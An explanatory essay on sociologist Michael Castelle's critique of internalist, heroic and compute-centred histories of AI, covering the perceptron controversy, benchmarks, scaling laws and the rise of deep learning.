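# Michael Castelle's critique of how the AI field tells its own history

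## Who is Michael Castelle, and which histories of AI are in dispute?

Michael Castelle is a sociologist and historian of computing, and an associate professor in the Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies at the University of Warwick. He studies machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples, as a social and technical practice. As part of this work, he criticizes how the AI field tells its own history. AI researchers tend to attribute their progress to a chain of good ideas, the persistence of a few pioneers or the growth of computing power, while Castelle offers a sociological account. The dispute also matters for forecasts of AI progress, which depend on some view of what has caused the progress so far.

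### From databases to machine learning

Castelle came to sociology from programming. He has a degree in computer science from Brown University and has worked as a software developer and consultant on projects including civic technology, online music sales, 3D animation software and multiplayer role-playing games. While working for the neurology department at the University of Chicago, he sat in on a science studies course, and he later wrote a doctorate in the university's sociology department under Andrew Abbott.

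That doctorate began with the question of what a sociology of databases would look like. In *Transaction and Message*, Castelle (2017) recalls that the online retailers he came across or briefly worked for all kept their operations in tables inside relational databases, and that people there often had little idea that one could do otherwise. One of his main cases is the transaction, a group of reads and writes that a computer system either completes or cancels in full. Transactions solve the problem of many users wanting to read and change the same data at the same moment, as when two airline clerks try to sell the last seat on a flight. Castelle argues that transactions were a precondition for electronic stock exchanges. He also argues that the changes in finance were as much political as technological, and he follows the competition between exchanges and the rules that regulators set for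 them.

The dissertation already argues about how to write the history of computing. Castelle credits historians such as James Cortada and Thomas Haigh with showing how much business mattered, through the people it employed and the money it spent, after it had become fashionable to treat the military as the main force behind the computer. He adds another cause, the needs of fast and complex financial systems, which he thinks historians had not fully taken in. Extending his argument from databases to AI is an inference, but its form, in which organisations with a pressing need shape a technical concept, carries over easily to machine learning.

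### Networks, training, benchmarks and compute

Haigh observes in a history column for Communications of the ACM that the term AI now refers almost exclusively to neural networks. He calls this a profound break with the methods behind earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI.

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar units. Each unit receives some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

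output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and deep learning is machine learning with many such layers. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the network can label photographs or continue sentences, though nobody has written rules for doing either. Researchers call this approach connectionism and contrast it with symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Castelle (2026), in *Is Language Social Action?*, says such a model chooses from roughly 100,000 tokens.

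In AI, "compute" means the amount of arithmetic that training or running a network takes and, loosely, the chips that do it. A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed score that researchers use to compare systems. Two laboratories can settle whose system does better on a benchmark without agreeing on why it does better. Koch and Peterson (2024) make this central to their history of the field, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. Using interviews and computational analysis, they argue that benchmarking prepared the way for the present concentration on ever-larger deep learning models.

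### The standard story

The usual history begins in the summer of 1956, when mathematicians and engineers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for a workshop whose proposal had given the field its name. Soon afterwards the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights that learned to sort simple patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such devices could not do, and most researchers left neural networks alone. Symbolic AI then disappointed its backers too, and funding shrank in the 1970s and again around 1990, periods the field calls AI winters. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight in a layered network contributes to the error, could train networks the perceptron's critics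 had given up on. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network in the yearly contest on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The network failed to include the right label in its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Laboratories then built larger and larger models, which kept improving, a trend the field calls scaling.

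Practitioners can tell this history even more briefly. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a researcher with 25 or 26 years in machine learning dates the "Deep Learning Revolution" to around 2012, about a dozen years after they entered the field, and says "that's when machine learning actually started to work".

The dispute is over what caused the events in this story. The dates are mostly correct, and people who agree on all of them can still explain the sequence quite differently.

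An internalist history explains a science by its own ideas, proofs and results, and leaves out institutions, money and culture. An internalist historian would give great weight to the theorems of 1969. This approach is appealing because the best-known limit of the perceptron takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose that a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. We want it to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

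- With both inputs at 0 the sum is 0 and the answer must be 0, so t is at least 0.
- With one input at 1 the sum is w₁ or w₂ alone and the answer must be 1, so each weight is greater than t.
- With both inputs at 1 the sum w₁ + w₂ is therefore greater than 2t, which is at least t. The unit answers 1, and that is wrong.

No choice of weights lets a single-layer perceptron compute the function. A second layer makes it possible, and backpropagation provides a way to train that layer. This makes the fall of the perceptron and the return of neural networks look like two steps of one argument, but the algebra does not explain the seventeen years between them. Researchers in 1969 knew that extra layers could compute the function, but they lacked an accepted way to train those layers. How many people look for a training method depends on jobs and grants as well as on mathematics.

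A heroic history credits progress to a few far-sighted people who held out against doubters. This kind of history best fits the years between 1986 and 2012. Hinton has recalled that referees rejected papers by Yann LeCun, another early champion of neural networks, even though LeCun's methods worked better on particular problems. A milder example is the podcast by Tom Mitchell, who founded the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Smith (2026), in *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, presents it as a celebration of the people and ideas behind the field, and reports Mitchell's wish to honour the "passion, curiosity, and humanity" of its pioneers. Because the podcast celebrates both people and ideas, it is both heroic and internalist, as popular histories often are.

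A compute-centred history treats growth in computing power as the main cause of AI progress. On this view, the ideas of 1986 were roughly good enough, but the chips were not yet powerful enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view a motto in the 1970s: "With enough power, anything will fly." Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* retells Moravec's comparison of symbolic AI researchers to people building ornithopters, elegant flapping-wing machines that stayed on the ground and needed a much bigger engine. Of the three kinds of history, this one is the easiest to use for forecasting, because one can measure computing power and extrapolate its growth.

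Historians themselves use the word "internalist", but "heroic" and "compute-centred" are only descriptive labels, and few people would apply either to their own work.

### Sociologists and historians of science

Professional historians of science moved away from purely internalist history decades ago, to the dismay of some newcomers. Asterisk's *What do Works in Progress and Social Text have in common?* recounts its writer's surprise that graduate school in the history of science involved "almost no learning about science". The writer had studied mathematics and physics and expected to learn the whole arc of scientific progress. The complaint has some merit, because a social historian who never reads the technical papers will struggle to explain why one method beat another. It applies less to Castelle than to most, since he can program.

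Much of the move came from the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), the study of how scientists come to accept claims. It took shape in Edinburgh in the 1970s, and David Bloor set out rules for it in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under one of them, the symmetry principle, sociologists must use the same kinds of cause to explain beliefs that people now consider true and those they now consider false.

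Changing opinion about neural networks illustrates the symmetry principle. Around 1970 most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and fifty years later most thought they were the way forward. A sociologist who follows the principle asks the same questions about both periods: who paid for the work, which machines people had, what counted as a good result, and what supervisors taught their students. This avoids explaining the first opinion by rivalry, fashion and grant money, and the second by the evidence. It does not imply that the two opinions are equally true. Critics of SSK object that evidence is itself a cause of belief, and that a rule of equal treatment leads sociologists to overlook it. Bloor answered that experience of the world is always one of the causes of belief, but that because people in both periods had such experience, it cannot by itself explain why they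 interpreted it differently.

Historians of computing pay attention to more tangible things, such as hardware, software, firms, funders and users. In slides for a talk at TU Wien, for example, Haigh notes that the Rockefeller Foundation funded the founding workshop at Dartmouth. Ludovico Rella has studied the graphics processing unit, a chip designed to draw images in video games and later used to train neural networks. He argues that money from gaming and cryptocurrency mining drove enormous growth in the chips' performance, and that this growth shifted how people understood AI, from symbolic rules towards the matrix multiplication that neural networks run on. Like the compute-centred account, Rella's treats computing power as very important, but he also asks who paid for it and why. In the early years, their reasons had little to do with AI.

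Some historians also doubt that AI has been a single field with one line of descent. In another instalment of the column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh recalls a 1996 textbook in which the philosopher Andy Clark listed three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, connectionism and artificial life. Artificial life, whose followers bred self-reproducing programs and watched them compete for processor time, has since disappeared from the standard story. A notice on the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list, gives the working title of Haigh's book on the subject as *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. *An introduction to the history of AI* goes further and treats AI as a diffuse collection of technologies and systems of power, rather than centring its history on a small set of elite academic projects in logic, statistics and computing.

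### Where Castelle makes the argument

Castelle has no single book or manifesto on the subject. The earliest directly relevant texts are two essays from September 2018, "Deep Learning as an Epistemic Ensemble" and "Social Theory for Generative Networks (and Vice Versa)". "The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks" followed in 2020, as an extended abstract at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, with a longer preprint. A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce imitations, such as fake photographs, and the other to distinguish them from real examples.

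In 2021 Castelle and the sociologist Jonathan Roberge edited a book, *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*. In the opening chapter, which they wrote together, they call for studying machine learning from its historical origins through to its political effects. Castelle also wrote *AI as super-controversy* (2024) with Marres and three other colleagues. It is a study of public disputes over AI, based on consultation with a broad group of experts in the United Kingdom.

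Castelle's most recent work is about language. In *Language machines* (2026, first published online in 2025), Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun ask why linguistic anthropologists paid so little attention to language technologies. They attribute this to the boundaries between disciplines and to scholars' assumptions about what language is. *Is Language Social Action?* appeared in the journal *Sociologica* on 6 August 2026.

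Castelle says most plainly how history should be written near the end of that last article, where he sides with Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of biology, who wrote that the material things scientists experiment on deserve as much attention as historians have given to "disembodied ideas". This is an open objection to internalist history. Other parts of the critique have to be pieced together. The 2021 chapter has two authors and *Language machines* has three, so neither can be read as Castelle's view alone. Castelle recounts how language models grew in layers, training text and parameters (their adjustable weights), but does not say which kind of growth mattered most. Nor does the article discuss scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. None of the works listed here is explicitly about forecasting, so what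 the critique implies for forecasts of AI is largely an inference from what Castelle and his co-authors say about the past.

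## What is wrong with the origin stories and the hero stories?

In their 2021 chapter, Castelle and Jonathan Roberge object that machine learning researchers describe their work and its past in technical terms, such as a new kind of network, a better training rule or a lower error. These researchers seldom have a theory of how people or programs affect one another beyond game theory, the mathematics of players who each choose a move in light of what the others may do. For example, the inventors of generative adversarial networks described the two networks as opponents in a game. Game theory takes the players and their payoffs as given, so it cannot explain how a research community came together, or why its members wanted a low error on one task and did not care about another.

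Roberge and Castelle also criticize their own side, social science. Much of its work on AI begins at "social impact", when the technology already exists and scholars can only record its effects on people. An example from the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, shows what that leaves out. To build Perspective, a Google program that flags abusive comments, developers had paid workers rate more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then trained a network to imitate the ratings. After its release in 2017, the program turned out to treat words such as "gay" and "black" as signs of abuse. The developers blamed training comments in which those words appeared too often in attacks, added harmless comments containing them, and retrained the network. Scholars who study impact can document the bias and the repair, but they miss the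 earlier question of why anyone thought it sensible to leave "toxic" loosely defined and let a machine learn its meaning from examples.

Their remedy is an "end-to-end" sociology. Engineers use the phrase for a network they train as one piece, from raw input to final output, instead of building each stage separately. Similarly, Roberge and Castelle want a single study to cover the whole span from origins to effects, including the technical work in between. This is a research programme that one chapter could hardly carry out. For the history, they rely a good deal on others, especially Mendon-Plasek, whose study is the next chapter in the book.

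### Machine learning before it was AI

The origin story that Roberge and Castelle single out begins in 1959, when Arthur Samuel of IBM published an article on "machine learning" about a checkers program that improved with practice. In this story, little else happens until machine learning returns in the 1980s. They call this a "just-so narrative", after Kipling's tales, which start from something familiar, such as the leopard's spots, and invent a past to explain it.

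Mendon-Plasek's evidence against it comes from pattern recognition, a field whose researchers built machines to sort images and signals. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, spoke at a conference session called "Learning Machines". They wanted a computer to tell a printed A from a printed O whatever the size, angle or typeface. Their method tried out sequences of operations on labelled images and kept those whose results separated the two letters, rather than comparing each letter with an ideal A. Selfridge argued that people learn what is significant from experience alone, so a machine might do the same.

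The two did this work informally, partly in their lunch hours, on a computer that an air-defence project no longer needed as much. Other researchers soon found that they could not tell whose machine was better. John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) trained a system on handwritten programming characters from twelve people and tested it on four others, and it got 80 per cent right. But Munson knew that the figure depended on how a laboratory had collected, scanned and cleaned its characters, so the difference between 80 per cent at one laboratory and 90 at another might mean very little.

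C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, had proposed a way to make such comparisons more meaningful in 1957. Instead of counting errors, one should weigh each by its cost and choose the decision with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a decision = sum over possible characters of (probability of the character × cost of the decision if that is the character)

Suppose a machine judges that a smudged digit has a 60 per cent chance of being a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of being a 9, and that misreading it is five times as bad as passing the form to a clerk. Reading it as a 4 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2, against 1 for the clerk, so the machine should pass the form on even though 4 is its best guess. Chow took this way of deciding from the statistician Abraham Wald, who had treated statistical decisions as a game between an experimenter and Nature. The game theory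 that Roberge and Castelle notice in machine learning today has therefore been there for a long time.

In 1962 Norman Abramson and David Braverman described what researchers would soon call supervised learning, in which the training examples include the right answers. By 1964 researchers were contrasting it with learning from unlabelled examples. Textbooks still make this distinction, which dates from a period when little happened, according to the usual history. *How we became instrumentalists (Again)*, a review of the data sciences since the Second World War, also traces pattern recognition and computational statistics from the 1950s onward.

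This evidence refutes the idea that research stopped. It is a weaker challenge to the idea that learning machines had little practical success, because commercial reading machines in 1968 still mostly compared characters with fixed templates. Jacob Rabinow, who built such machines, said that nobody had ever asked for one that taught itself, "not even semi-seriously". Mendon-Plasek (2022), in *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950-1995*, goes further and argues that machine learning took over much of AI around 1990 because researchers' values had changed, not because it performed better. This claim is harder to judge. If laboratories could not agree on how to measure performance, it is unclear what "performed better" would have meant to them, and agreeing on a measure is itself partly a change of values.

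### "AI" as a label

The pattern recognition researchers dropped out of the story partly because they were not called AI, and historians of AI have naturally focused on the community that was. *How 1950s ideas about creativity in machine learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2021) cites a remark by Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, that by 1955 machine learning researchers had already split from the people who "became the AI community".

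In *Conjoined Twins*, the column that opens a series on AI's past, Haigh describes "artificial intelligence" as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to attach their projects to lofty goals, win support and strengthen their position in the new discipline of computer science. Before that, the computing enthusiast Edmund Berkeley had called any automatic computer a mechanical brain. The founders of AI narrowed the meaning of thinking to tasks that were hard to program, such as proving theorems. They did well out of it: four of the eleven men who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade were leaders of AI.

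The 1956 Dartmouth workshop is a fair starting point for the label "AI" but a poor one for the research. Bender (2026) points out that the workshop's proposal already ranged over programming languages, computational complexity and neural networks, and argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. *An introduction to the history of AI* treats both the workshop and Alan Turing's 1950 paper as "origin myths", and places AI in a history of management that starts in the 1500s. That frame is useful for asking whom the technology serves, but much too wide for asking why researchers replaced hand-written rules with neural networks.

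Historians who reject the myths also disagree with one another. Haigh writes that by the early 1970s broken promises were making government funders reluctant to continue their support. Mendon-Plasek considers the tale of overpromising one of the field's own morality stories, and instead blames a reorganisation at the US Department of Defense in which AI was an afterthought.

### What the perceptron theorems settled

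The best case study of how such a story forms is Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), an Edinburgh thesis in the tradition of the sociology of scientific knowledge. Olazaran interviewed many of the people who had fought over Rosenblatt's perceptron and asked how the argument ended.

Part of the answer is mathematical. Minsky and Papert analysed a more general machine than Rosenblatt's. Each of its units takes some of the points in an image as input and outputs 1 or 0, and the machine compares a weighted sum of these outputs with a threshold. One task for such a machine is parity, which means telling whether the number of black points is odd. If a machine can do this with units that each take at most k of the n points, it will still give the right answers after its weights are averaged over every rearrangement of the image, because parity depends only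 on the number of black points, m. The averaged sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be below the threshold at m = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold n times. This requires a polynomial of degree at least n, so at least one unit must take the entire image as input. The perceptron's appeal had been that it combined many small, local observations, which cannot work for parity.

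Readers drew conclusions from the book that went well beyond its theorems. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a course on neural networks, compares the two. Minsky and Papert proved that units with a bounded view cannot detect whether a figure is connected, and readers concluded that neural networks were useless for vision. No method for training several layers was known, and readers concluded that none existed. Minsky and Papert encouraged this when they discussed extending the perceptron to more layers and gave "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls that "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". In the book, however, the remark is part of a sentence that proposes research to confirm or reject the judgement.

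Olazaran wanted to know why so many people acted as though the matter was closed. The two leading opponents, Minsky and Rosenblatt, had attended the same high school in the Bronx, and colleagues remembered watching their quarrels at conferences as entertainment. Money was also at stake. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert later admitted to some hostility in the work and a wish to stop funds from being wasted.

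Following the symmetry principle, Olazaran looks for exaggeration on both sides, in neural networks and in symbolic AI. The US Navy's research office announced the perceptron in a press release in 1958, and an Oklahoma newspaper called it a Frankenstein monster. Rosenblatt complained about the coverage. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an equally excited piece on Shakey, a symbolic AI robot at SRI. It included predictions of human-level machines within eight years, which Minsky denied having made. One of Shakey's builders told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but had brought the group useful notoriety. Exaggeration alone can hardly explain why the perceptron lost if symbolic AI benefited from it too.

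For Olazaran, a controversy closes when one side no longer has the resources to contest the other's claims. Minsky and Papert had spent years reworking Rosenblatt's results, and answering them would have taken even more work. SRI's neural network group had already turned to Shakey, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. According to a citation analysis that Haigh reports, researchers in the 1970s cited work on neural networks far less often than symbolic work. This made the case for neural networks sound less plausible each year, until the dispute reopened in the late 1980s.

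Olazaran also proposes a rule that is harder to accept, that one side's technical superiority results from closure and so can never cause it. But the parity theorem would be true whoever had won. The rule makes more sense for the step from the theorem to giving up on neural networks, which was a bet about future research, on which little evidence existed in 1969. It is still uncertain how much progress this bet lost. The course chapter estimates over a decade, while a reader commenting on the online essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that silicon was then so expensive that neural networks could not have worked twenty years earlier anyway.

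A 2020 essay in Triple Ampersand draws on Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch to separate the "research-area" version of the dispute, in which specialists argue over details, from the "official history" that commentators repeat. Papert also disliked the official version. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), he retells it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, and remarks that its romance must have added to the excitement around connectionism.

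### The lone believers

Official histories depend on heroes as well as villains. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the boom to "three visionaries who pursued unorthodox ideas in the face of widespread criticism". They are Hinton; Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet.

The article is well researched, but its own facts count against this sentence. Huang was not thinking about neural networks when Nvidia opened its graphics chips to other uses in 2006, and Li was hardly thinking about them either. Only Hinton persisted with the idea that succeeded. The three projects fit together, but none of the three people had planned it. One reader commented that the doubters had been right about each component, since only the combination worked. The scepticism was also not quite universal, since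 banks were using Yann LeCun's neural networks to process cheques by the mid-1990s.

The article mentions other people without giving them credit. Li's team calculated that labelling the images with student help would take more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, did it in two years, with three people checking each of 14 million pictures, but they appear in the article only as affordable labour. The article also does not explain who paid for Hinton's research in the lean years, and it leaves out stubborn people whose ideas did not win. Douglas Lenat worked from 1984 until 2023 on Cyc, a vast store of hand-written common-sense rules. He was at least as persistent as anybody in deep learning, but nobody uses his story to show that persistence leads to success.

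Still, Hinton and Li did persist, and it was difficult. Hinton moved through four institutions between 1976 and 1986 in search of an academic home. Li continued with ImageNet after a mentor advised against it, and nearly ran out of money. If everyone had followed the consensus, no one would have been left to reopen the question. Olazaran's scheme includes such people, as losers who carry on in isolation and hope for another chance, but it does not explain why these particular people did so when most of their colleagues moved on.

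Mendon-Plasek comments that whoever tells the story of Hinton's job search is also recommending a way of life to researchers. The article supports this, since it ends with a hope for "a new generation of stubborn nonconformists". Such a story can still be true, but it becomes a problem when it also serves as an explanation. *Machine Learning's Arc Of History* uses it this way, presenting Hinton as "the glue" between a winter in which almost no one worked on neural networks and a present in which everyone does.

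### What insiders know

Technology's Stories, an online history magazine, observes that AI's developers have written most of its histories, usually from an American point of view. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has defended such technical histories and complained that newer histories of computing are "dumbed down" for outsiders. He argues that students can learn from how earlier researchers solved problems and from where they failed. Mendon-Plasek accepts these histories as long as no one mistakes them for the only kind.

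The critics depend on insiders more than this suggests. Olazaran's best evidence about motives comes from Minsky, Papert and their opponents, and two researchers who knew neural networks commented on his draft. But insiders' testimony needs checking. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote of "hundreds" of perceptron projects, while Minsky remembered "maybe thousands" when Olazaran interviewed him. Newell (1983) was franker than most about this problem, and offered his personal history of AI as "grist for the historian's mill" rather than serious history. Some practitioners now want to write more rigorous history, and *The Missing Interdiscipline* proposes that machine learning researchers study their field's past systematically, under explicit rules of method.

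A stronger reply for insiders is that a social account must still explain why the method worked. In the case of Munson's machine, Army and Navy money explains why a laboratory in California was teaching a computer to read handwritten programs, and the customs of the field explain why 80 per cent seemed a respectable start. Neither explains how the machine could read handwriting from four people whose writing it had not been trained on. Explaining that requires looking at the characters, the features the machine measured and how it set its weights. The symmetry principle allows this, provided the historian examines the technical details of failed methods just as closely.

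## What explains the rise of deep learning, if not ideas or computing power alone?

Anyone who rejects the hero stories can still accept a simpler history, in which neural networks began to work once computers got faster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, made the best-known case for it in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He describes a cycle in which researchers build their own knowledge of a problem, such as an expert's principles of chess, into a program. The program improves at first, which pleases them, but then stops improving. Eventually somebody overtakes them with a general method, based on search or learning, that improves with more computation. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

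Albanie, who tests AI models for a living, calls this view the "Compute Theory of Everything" and came to it after a similar defeat in early 2021, when a simple system trained with far more compute beat the computer vision designs Albanie had spent months on. Albanie traces the theory to Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the optic nerve does about ten billion edge-detecting operations a second. Stanford's computers were more than a million times too slow to match it. In 1998 Moravec added that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers "get access to faster hardware".

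### The scaling law and its successor

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. As long as nothing else held the model back, they found:

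loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. A model that typically gave the right token a 10 per cent chance would then give it about 13 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The returns diminished steeply but very regularly, and the team saw "no signs of deviation" from the trend at the largest scales they tried.

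That formula is now history. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that Kaplan's team had underrated data. They fitted this instead:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that remains at any scale, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann's team would increase both about threefold, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On most tasks, Chinchilla beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute. Since 2024, laboratories have also spent heavily on training by trial and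 error and on letting models reason for longer before they answer, and neither formula covers this.

The correction is awkward for a purely compute-centred history because the results from a given amount of compute depended partly on how researchers thought they should use it. For about two years, laboratories built models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had twenty.

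Researchers' beliefs about their field's history also contributed, according to MacKenzie (2026), a sociologist at Edinburgh. *AI's Scale* traces the drive for scale partly to an influential reading of that history. Hinton told *Wired* in 2019 that neural network researchers had blamed their early failures on their algorithms, but "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale". Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, took the same lesson to OpenAI, which he helped to found in 2015. Sam Altman, another founder, recalls an almost religious belief that deep learning would keep improving with scale. The founders held this belief about five years before Kaplan's team had the measurements to support it. People who accepted the compute-centred history spent money on computing power, and their spending then made that history a more accurate description of events.

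### Tinkering and test scores

Castelle starts from researchers' daily work. The title of the 2018 essay, "Deep Learning as an Epistemic Ensemble", suggests a set of things that produce knowledge together rather than a single algorithm. In 2020, Castelle co-led a University of Cambridge session called *A Feeling for the (Neural) Organism*. Its synopsis describes AI as an experimental science with "arguably limited theoretical guidance", whose practitioners tinker with a "growing menagerie of arcane architectures". They justify each design mainly by its accuracy on standard datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

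Participants in the session tinkered with networks themselves, following and adjusting code for a perceptron, the layered networks of 1986, LeCun's digit reader LeNet (1989), and two deep networks that later did well on ImageNet. The title comes from Evelyn Fox Keller's biography of the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who knew individual maize plants intimately. Castelle wanted historians to have some of the same familiarity with networks, which partly answers the complaint that social historians of science skip the science.

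Practitioners of the time gave similar descriptions. Campolo and Crawford (2020) quote Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who said in 2018 that it was "still anyone's guess" why deep networks learn so easily from images and speech. Koch and Peterson cite a 2020 paper in which Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, jokingly credits the success of some new designs to "divine benevolence". They also recount a 2017 quarrel that began when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an awards speech. LeCun replied furiously that abandoning effective methods because nobody can explain them is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. He accepted that practice had run ahead of theory but denied that this was a fault.

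Still, tinkering cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers tinkered with every other method too, and most of those methods faded.

In the 2026 article, Castelle follows one line of experiments from word vectors to ChatGPT. A word vector is a list of a hundred or more numbers that stands for a word. In 2013 Google researchers trained a small network to learn these lists based on which words appeared near one another in news articles. The numbers have meaning only in relation to other words' numbers. Castelle points out that the engineers had built a rigid version of Ferdinand de Saussure's 1916 theory of meaning without reading him. By 2019 the models had more layers, more text and a mechanism called attention, which adjusts the numbers for each word or part of a word based on the surrounding text, so that "bank" has different numbers near "river" than near "loan". Larger models followed,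 trained on dozens of languages and millions of lines of code. OpenAI then trained them further on tens of thousands of human-made examples of dialogue, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Castelle interprets this sequence with two terms that Rheinberger used in a study of how biologists learned to make proteins in test tubes. An epistemic thing is what researchers are still trying to understand through experiments, and a technical object is a tool stable enough to use without thinking about it. Each can turn into the other. For computational linguists, language as a pattern of words occurring together was an epistemic thing. Years of experiments turned it into the large language model, a technical object that works but is opaque. Computer scientists and social scientists now experiment on the model, so it has become an epistemic thing again.

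This describes the change well but explains less about its causes, and Castelle does not discuss who paid for it. The dialogue examples do pose a problem for the compute-centred account, though Castelle does not draw that conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), whose paper Castelle cites for this step, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Which model is better depends on whether the goal is to predict the next token well or to give a useful answer.

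### Who decided what counted as success?

Koch and Peterson supply much of the institutional history that Castelle's article lacks. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers and the officials who had brought formal testing into AI. They also read the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of symbolic AI, and decades of editorials in *AI Magazine*. To check these accounts, they searched for keywords of five approaches to AI in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, and estimated how each approach's publication rate had changed.

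Their account centres on the American defence research agency DARPA. From the 1960s it gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars with little supervision. One history of the agency describes managers who judged projects by how nervous the speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted. After symbolic AI's commercial products disappointed buyers in the 1980s, the agency wanted a firmer way to judge projects. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Every team would run its program on recordings it had not seen before, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would have to share their methods.

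The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants: a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. BBN won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won easily. Such models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

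A shared test set solved the problem of how to compare machines, which had troubled Munson and other pattern recognition researchers. It also narrowed the field's aims. Researchers had valued programs that were simple, explainable or able to learn from few examples, and journals had asked for evidence of these qualities. Over time, the main venues came close to requiring a record score for publication. The safest course for a young researcher was then to make a small improvement to the current record-holding program.

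Sutton also uses speech recognition as an example and cites an earlier DARPA contest. The bitter lesson therefore relies on the institution that Koch and Peterson describe. General methods may well have been better all along, but without an agreed score, researchers who favored other methods could have kept denying it.

In the publication data, the number of neural network papers rose sharply from 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat, in a field that was growing fast. This is good evidence that AI research narrowed, but weaker evidence that benchmarks caused it. Keywords record what researchers call their work, and there is no second AI field without benchmarks to compare. Benchmarks also existed alongside a wide variety of methods through the 1990s and 2000s. Koch and Peterson recognise this, and they explain the change around 2012 largely by graphics chips and big datasets, so they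 disagree with Albanie less than their subject might suggest.

### AlexNet, told three ways

All three kinds of history cite as support the 2012 ImageNet contest, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with a network known as AlexNet. Koch and Peterson give its lead over the runner-up as over 10 per cent, and MacKenzie gives it as 40 per cent. Both are right, because AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent, which makes AlexNet's rate 10.9 percentage points lower, or about 42 per cent lower in relative terms. The network had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom on two Nvidia graphics chips, using about 1.3 million images from the larger ImageNet collection.

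In the heroic version, Hinton, who had believed in neural networks for decades, finally proves the doubters wrong with two gifted students. This explains why anyone entered a neural network when most of the field preferred other methods. It also explains why this team could make one work, since training such networks took a great deal of practical skill that nobody had written down. But it does not explain why the success came when it did, because Hinton had been just as convinced in 1992 and 2002.

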